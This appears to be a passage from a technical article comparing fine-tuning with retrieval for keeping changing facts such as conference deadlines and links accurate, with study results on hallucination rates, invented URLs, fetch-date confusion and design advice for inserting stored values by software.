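| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October 2026 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 4% |

Kalai and most of his colleagues on the paper work at OpenAI, whose newest models still guess more than half the time.

A low hallucination rate doesn't by itself make a model useful, because a model can achieve one by declining almost every question. In a September 2026 ranking, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that can't hold many facts. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* reports that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model at the time, 57%, but a hallucination rate of 86%. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 37% of all the questions and declined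 only 6%.

Gemini 4 Carbon shows that a knowledgeable model can still decline to answer. It had the best overall AA-Omniscience score in October, with a hallucination rate of 11%. Google's earlier Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88%, and The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports a drop of 38 points for its successor. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of that model's improvement on the company's general index to lower hallucination.

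The older rates aren't strictly comparable with the new ones, because in October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed test questions that had become too easy. This probably matters little, because the rate excludes questions that a model gets right. Removing questions that most models got right shouldn't change it much, and certainly not from 88% to 4%.

Companies can evidently reduce guessing a great deal, but these rates are for their models as released, on general knowledge. A developer's own fine-tuning could raise them again. A thousand question-answer pairs that all end in a date might undo some of the training that taught the model to decline. A developer can check by asking the model about unannounced deadlines before and after fine-tuning, and counting the dates it gives.

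## Fine-tuning compared with looking the fact up

Since 2023, several research groups have given models the same facts by fine-tuning and by retrieval and compared the answers. Retrieval usually did better, often by a wide margin. The gap is smaller in the latest results, but hardly any of these tests required an exact date or URL.

### Head-to-head tests

For their 2023 comparison, Ovadia and colleagues collected Wikipedia text about events in the United States between August and November of that year, after the models' cutoffs. They had GPT-4 write multiple-choice questions from the text and kept 910 of them. They then fine-tuned three models on the text, with or without ten paraphrases of each passage, and compared them with untrained models that had up to five retrieved passages in the prompt. These are the percentages of correct answers, where guessing would get 25%:

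| Model | Untrained | Fine-tuned on the text | Fine-tuned with paraphrases | Untrained, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1 | 50.4 | 58.8 | 87.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3 | 21.9 | 39.2 | 58.5 |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6 | 51.1 | 56.6 | 87.6 |

Fine-tuning on the original text raised Mistral's accuracy by about 2 points, while retrieval raised it by 39. Llama 2 did worse than guessing after training on the original text. Accuracy rose with each added paraphrase, so more paraphrases might have narrowed the gap. The models were trained for at most five passes over the data, which is very few for a fact that appears in one passage.

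The comparison also favoured retrieval, because GPT-4 wrote each question from a single passage and the store contained that passage.

These scores don't measure exact recall, because the model never wrote an answer. The program attached each of the four options to the question and took the one to which the model gave the highest probability. Ovadia and colleagues had also removed URLs from the text, so no model could have learned one from it.

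Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2024), in *Fine Tuning vs. Retrieval Augmented Generation for Less Popular Knowledge*, came closer to testing exact recall. They asked twelve models, with 80 million to 11 billion weights, about people and things that include many obscure ones, and had the models write their answers. An answer counted if it contained the right string, so a reply naming both 12 March and 26 March would have passed. The table gives results for two of the models on one of the three question sets:

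| Setup | StableLM2 (1.6 billion weights) | Llama 3 (8 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 17.0% | 32.5% |
| Fine-tuned on generated questions and answers | 21.8% | 32.8% |
| Untrained, with a real search | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Untrained, always given the summary of the right page | 76.1% | 81.3% |

Fine-tuning barely improved Llama 3's test results. This may be partly because another model generated the training questions from the page summaries, and those questions may not have covered every fact in the test. Retrieval did much better, but scores were about 20 points lower with a real search than when the right page was always supplied.

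In their January 2026 comparison, Yang and colleagues used more than 10,000 questions about events of 2024 that required connecting several facts. Continued pretraining raised Mistral 7B's score from 27.6% to 32.0%, retrieval raised it to 65.4%, and training on question-answer pairs raised it to 81.3%. However, the training and test questions came from the same passages, although DeepSeek-R1 wrote one set and GPT-4 the other. The retrieval model's prompt included three sample questions, but the model had no training on the task. A fairer test would have trained it on the same questions.

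Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence for fine-tuning in *Synthetic Mixed Training*. They had a large model rewrite documents in the style of Active Reading and generate questions with explained answers, then trained smaller models on equal amounts of both. In their best version, each rewritten document also focused on one of the generated questions. They tested two models with 8 billion weights on short stories, medical documents and financial documents. The trained models beat retrieval in five of the six combinations of model and document type.

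Fine-tuning's average margin over retrieval was small, at 2.6% in relative terms, which is less than two points if retrieval scores 65%. It lost only on the financial documents, and with only one of the two models. Those documents were the only set where the models had to write their answers instead of choosing from a list. The stories may also be hard for retrieval, because a question about a whole plot can depend on passages that the search doesn't return together, whereas a deadline is in one sentence.

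Fine-tuning also needed a lot of generated text to match retrieval. Han and colleagues estimate that a model with 14 billion weights needed generated text about 100 times as long as the stories, and a model with 1.7 billion weights needed about 800 times. At those ratios, a 150-token conference announcement would require 15,000 to 120,000 tokens of generated text. The documents didn't change during the experiment, so the researchers never had to regenerate this text.

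Larger models needed less text, so fine-tuning might do better on the much larger commercial models. But the largest model tested in these four comparisons has 14 billion weights.

Retrieval did badly in one recent test. In *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) invented events for 2030 to 2035, with details such as a typhoon's wind speed of 130 knots. With three existing retrieval methods, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 17%. It declined to answer 73% of the time, even when the relevant facts were in the prompt.

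Developers train chat models to decline questions about things they can't know. A typhoon in 2032 looks like one of those things, and next year's deadline might too. The low score probably reflects this model and these methods more than retrieval in general, since retrieval answered every pair of questions correctly in *Engram Injection*.

To counter the refusals, Zheng and colleagues trained models first on generated news articles about the events, then on pairs of answers in which the worse one was outdated, invented or a needless refusal. When the model had no information on the subject of a question, the refusal was the better answer. This training data is close to the mixture of known and unannounced deadlines that Gekhman and colleagues left untested. The method beat earlier ones by about 14 points, and adding ten retrieved facts to the prompt raised the scores further.

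### No search, or the wrong page

A system that looks facts up can fail if the model controls when to search, because it may not search at all. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested four models from the first half of 2026 on the same 1,000 prompts from real users. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825.

Searching didn't always help either. Another model rated the answers' accuracy on a scale up to 5. On the prompts for which GPT-5.3-chat chose to search, it scored 3.50, compared with 2.81 when the researchers switched search off. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 3.29 with search and 3.41 without. The rating model came within a point of human raters only 67% to 77% of the time, so Claude's slightly lower score with search may be noise, but there is no sign that searching helped it.

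A developer can avoid the first of these failures by having the program run a search whenever a user asks about a deadline, rather than letting the model decide whether to search.

The search may then return the wrong page. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), a survey, points out that retrieval moves the reliability problem from the model to the search, because a model will faithfully quote a wrong passage. In the tests by Soudani and colleagues, the best search put the right paragraph first for 59% of the questions in the set above and among the top five for 88%. Supplying three paragraphs instead of one raised Llama 3's accuracy from 61.5% to 66.7%, but supplying five added little more. Ovadia and colleagues found no single number of passages that worked best across models and subjects.

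The searches did better on obscure subjects than on popular ones, the opposite of what happens with recall from the weights. Soudani and colleagues suggest this is because fewer misleading documents mention an obscure subject. That would help in a search for a small conference's date, but the conference's own pages from earlier years are misleading, since they have nearly the same wording and a different date.

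### Invented links and dead links

Even with a search engine, models cite pages that don't exist. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the links that ten systems from 2025 gave in answers to 100 research questions. They separated invented links from dead ones as follows:

1. A program requests the page. If the server returns an error or doesn't respond, the link counts as not opening. One error code, 403, doesn't count, because sites often return it to block automated visitors.
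2. For each link that didn't open, the program looks for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages.
3. If the archive has a copy from any date, the page once existed and the link is stale. If it has none, Rao and colleagues count the link as invented.

Between 5% and 18% of the links didn't open, and 3% to 13% had probably never existed. Here are five of the systems, where "deep research" means a mode that searches in many steps and writes a long report:

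| System | Didn't open | Probably invented | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o with search | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

A stale link suggests that the system found the page in an outdated index, so a fresher index would help. An invented link can't have come from an index, and Rao and colleagues suspect that the models blend patterns from retrieved pages into a plausible new address, much as a half-trained model does with patterns in its weights.

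Rao and colleagues describe their rates for invented links as lower bounds, which is doubtful because a real page that the archive never saved counts as invented once it disappears. This could easily happen to a small conference's instructions page. On the other hand, the test doesn't measure how often links open but lead to the wrong page, such as last year's instructions.

They also built urlhealth, a short program that applies much the same test to links. They gave it to three models as a tool, so that the models could check their links and replace the bad ones before answering. On 435 questions, the share of links that didn't open fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

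Those figures cover only links that the checker confirmed as broken. It couldn't classify another 10% to 20%, mostly because of paywalls, timeouts and blocks on automated visitors. When Rao and colleagues opened a sample of 600 of these in a real browser, 11% were dead. If that rate holds for each model, the checker missed dead links amounting to about 2% of all the links from GPT-5.1 and Claude, more than the share it confirmed. Of all the links GPT-5.1 proposed, 1.8% were still probably invented.

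With a weaker model, GPT-5 nano, 7.5% of the links were still bad at the end. It ran the checker and then proposed the same rejected links again, for up to 14 rounds. Ordinary code could delete rejected links without relying on the model to remove them.

### Dates attached to sources

Suppose the store contains both the first announcement, which gives a deadline of 12 March, and the later one extending it to 26 March. Their publication dates should show which is current. Programs that collect web pages often also record the day they fetched each page, but that date doesn't show which deadline is current, since a program may have fetched the old announcement this morning and the new one yesterday.

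Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026) found in *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* that fetch dates can nevertheless change a model's answer. In one example, an older version of a Wikipedia page lists an ice hockey player with the Columbus Blue Jackets, and a newer version lists him with the Boston Bruins. The model sees both versions with their real dates and has to say which team he plays for on 16 July 2025, after the move. One version also has a fetch date of 16 July, and the other has 17 July. The researchers swapped only these two fetch dates.

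In a test on 595 pages, five open-weight models gave fewer exactly correct answers when the older version of a page was given the fetch date that matched the question. Their accuracy fell by 38 to 51 percentage points. Qwen2.5, with 72 billion weights, fell from 77.1% to 28.3%. In most of the answers that became wrong, the models gave the outdated value. In a further test on 128 other pages, accuracy still fell by 38 to 51 points when the models were told not to choose by fetch date.

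The strongest current models mostly avoid this error. On the same 128 pages, the swap lowered the scores of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 by no more than 2.3 points. On invented records, both got every answer right when set to reason at length. With less reasoning, Fable lost 14 points, but only one of its 256 answers gave the outdated value alone. The other inexact answers mentioned both values or added extra text to the current one. The effect was also small in the open models when both fetch dates were months after the date in the question. The risk is greatest for developers who run small open models on freshly fetched pages.

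The safest approach is to have a program pick the version of a page that was current on the date in question and show the model only that one. When Oh and colleagues did this, exact answers about the earlier date rose by 15 to 31 points compared with showing both versions without fetch dates. The program has to know that the two texts are versions of the same page, which is easy for a calendar with one record per conference and year.

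### One update in both designs

When the conference moves its deadline from 12 March to 26 March and its instructions page to a new address, a developer with a closed-book model would have to do something like this:

1. Write new training texts that give 26 March and the new address, with the year, and mark 12 March as the previous date. The earlier experiments suggest about 50 exposures for a value as long as an address.
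2. Find every older training text that gives 12 March as the current deadline, and rewrite it.
3. Add a sample of other facts for replay, after checking that they are still correct.
4. Save the current weights or adapter, then train.
5. Test the new values in several wordings, along with the old date, other conferences' deadlines and conferences that haven't announced one.
6. Put the new version into service.

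With a store, the list is shorter:

1. Edit the record, and delete the old announcement or mark it as superseded.
2. Update the search index, and clear any saved answers that contain the old values.
3. Ask a few questions that should bring up this record.

Training takes some of the extra work, but testing probably takes more. Editing one record leaves the other records as they were, whereas any round of training may change any answer. Suppose the developer asks the fine-tuned model $n$ randomly chosen questions about other deadlines and it gets all of them right. Its true error rate, $p$, could still be above zero. The highest rate at which a clean result would have a 5% chance is given by

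$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

To be reasonably sure that fewer than 1% of the other answers are wrong, the developer has to test about 300 of them, find no errors, and repeat the test after every update.

The amount of forgetting a test finds also depends on which facts it covers. In *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026), researchers continued pretraining a 9-billion-weight model on facts that change over time, such as who coaches a team, and replayed some older facts to protect them. The model kept the replayed facts, but among facts of the same kind that weren't replayed, it lost about 25% of the past-year answers it had originally got right. Its accuracy on facts from another source didn't fall. Testing only the replayed facts, or only general knowledge, would have missed this loss.

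Undoing an update is also harder in a fine-tuned model. Suppose the organisers' email had a misprint, and the new deadline is really 25 March. In the store, someone edits the record again. The developer of the fine-tuned model can train once more, which adds a third date to the two the model has already learned, or go back to the version saved before the update. But that version lacks every later update too, so if twenty other conferences have since moved their deadlines, the developer has to train on those again and repeat the tests.

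The store also needs maintenance. *The Evolution of Support* (2026), from the review site Yelp, describes a customer service chatbot that retrieves from about 370 help articles. A scheduled job fetches the updated articles once a day, and the chatbot loads them when it starts, so an answer can be a day or more out of date. That delay is fine for most help articles but not the day before a deadline. For a different assistant, which answers questions about businesses, Yelp (2026) replaced the prototype's occasional data snapshots with indexes that update almost immediately.

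The help chatbot's search also misses some articles. On Yelp's own test questions, its top five results included about 94% of the relevant articles. If each question has one relevant article, the model doesn't receive it for about 6 in 100 questions. A conference calendar can do better, because a program can look up the record by the conference's name and year instead of searching for similar text. The program only has to work out which conference the user means.

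The two designs also differ in how much a single mistake affects. A typing error in one record gives a wrong date for one conference, while a bad round of training can damage answers about many. But if the store or the search goes down, every answer that depends on it fails, while a closed-book model keeps working. The missing answers are obvious to the developer, provided the program doesn't let the model answer from memory instead.

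### Training a model to use what it retrieves

Fine-tuning and retrieval can work together, but training a model on facts doesn't necessarily help it answer from retrieved text. When Ovadia and colleagues added retrieval to their fine-tuned models, all three did worse than the same models with retrieval but no fine-tuning. Even the version of Mistral trained on paraphrases scored 83.0%, down from 87.5% without fine-tuning. In Han and colleagues' experiments, however, trained models with retrieval beat retrieval alone by 9.1% in relative terms.

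The method of training may explain some of the difference. Soudani and colleagues found that StableLM2, given the right page summary, answered 76.1% of the questions before fine-tuning and 5.9% after they trained all its weights on a set of generated question-answer pairs. With a LoRA adapter trained on the same pairs, it answered 74.8%, and with an adapter trained on better questions, 82.1%. The pairs contained no documents, so training all the weights may have taught the model to answer without using the text in its prompt.

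Soudani and colleagues conclude that adding fine-tuning to retrieval helps models of up to 3 billion weights and harms larger ones. Their results are more mixed, because Llama 3 barely changed and their largest model improved on two of the three question sets.

A more direct approach is to put retrieved text into the training examples, so that the model practises finding the answer there. *FedRAG* (2025), a software framework for this kind of training, includes a small experiment in which the share of exact answers rose from 17% to 27% in one run and from 27% to 34% in another. This is only weak support, because the untrained system's score differed between the two runs by at least as much as training added in either. Soudani and colleagues also mention RAFT, which trains a model to ignore retrieved documents that don't help with the question.

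For deadlines, each training example could contain a record with an invented date and an answer that repeats it. Putting the date in the record also follows OpenAI's advice to include everything the response needs in the example. The same conference should appear with different dates in different examples, so that memorising one date would make the model worse at predicting the others, and copying from the record would be the only reliable way to lower the loss. Some examples should have no date in the record and an answer saying that the organisers haven't announced one. The developer wouldn't have to train the model again when a deadline moves, because copying works the same way for any date.

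### What to keep out of the weights

A developer may still want the weights to hold knowledge that changes slowly, such as the conference's subject, how its reviewing works and what its jargon means. A model that knows these things can understand a vague question or write a better search query. Han and colleagues got a gain from combining training with retrieval, which suggests that such knowledge can help even when the documents are available.

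Deadlines, fees and addresses belong in the store. It would also be sensible to remove them from the fine-tuning texts, or replace them with a placeholder such as "the date on the deadlines page". Otherwise the model learns values that will later contradict the record, and models sometimes output a memorised value instead of the one in the prompt. Editing the fine-tuning texts doesn't remove what the model learned in pretraining, so the prompt should still include an instruction that the record overrides anything else.

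### Letting software write the address

A model may write the wrong address even when the right one is in the prompt. Yelp's engineers list this among their most notable unexpected problems. The help articles contained many links, and the models often made up others. Yelp's software now checks that every link in an answer comes from one of the retrieved articles. A check like this would have stopped the unregistered domains in Netcraft's login test from reaching a user. But it would accept a link from the wrong article, since the prompt can contain up to five articles.

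Yelp doesn't say whether software also inserts the links. A developer can go further and arrange things so that the model never writes an address at all:

1. The store keeps the address of the instructions page under a short code, such as `L1`.
2. When the program puts the record into the prompt, it replaces the address with the code and a description, "instructions for authors".
3. The model writes its answer with `L1` where the link should go.
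4. The program checks that `L1` is one of the codes it supplied, then replaces it with the stored address. If the model has written an unknown code or an address of its own, the program rejects the answer.

A model that gets a 20-token address right two times in three would get a two-token code right about 96% of the time, and the program catches any code it didn't supply. Octen's search system works similarly, except that its model has to remember which code belongs to which page. In this setup the codes are in the prompt, so the developer can change them without training.

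The program can insert the deadline in the same way, but then the model can't use the date to answer "Is 20 March too late to send my paper?" The program could instead compare the dates itself and give the model the result, or it could show the model the deadline and then check every date in the answer against the record. Yelp is even stricter with cancellations and disputes about reviews, where mistakes can have serious consequences. Its chatbot shows a fixed text, and the model only has to recognise what the user is asking about.

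Software that inserts stored values will insert a wrong one if the record is wrong. A daily check of the stored links would detect that the old instructions page had disappeared, but not that the organisers had left it online with last year's instructions, because the link would still open. Someone has to compare the record with the conference's own announcement, or write a program that does.
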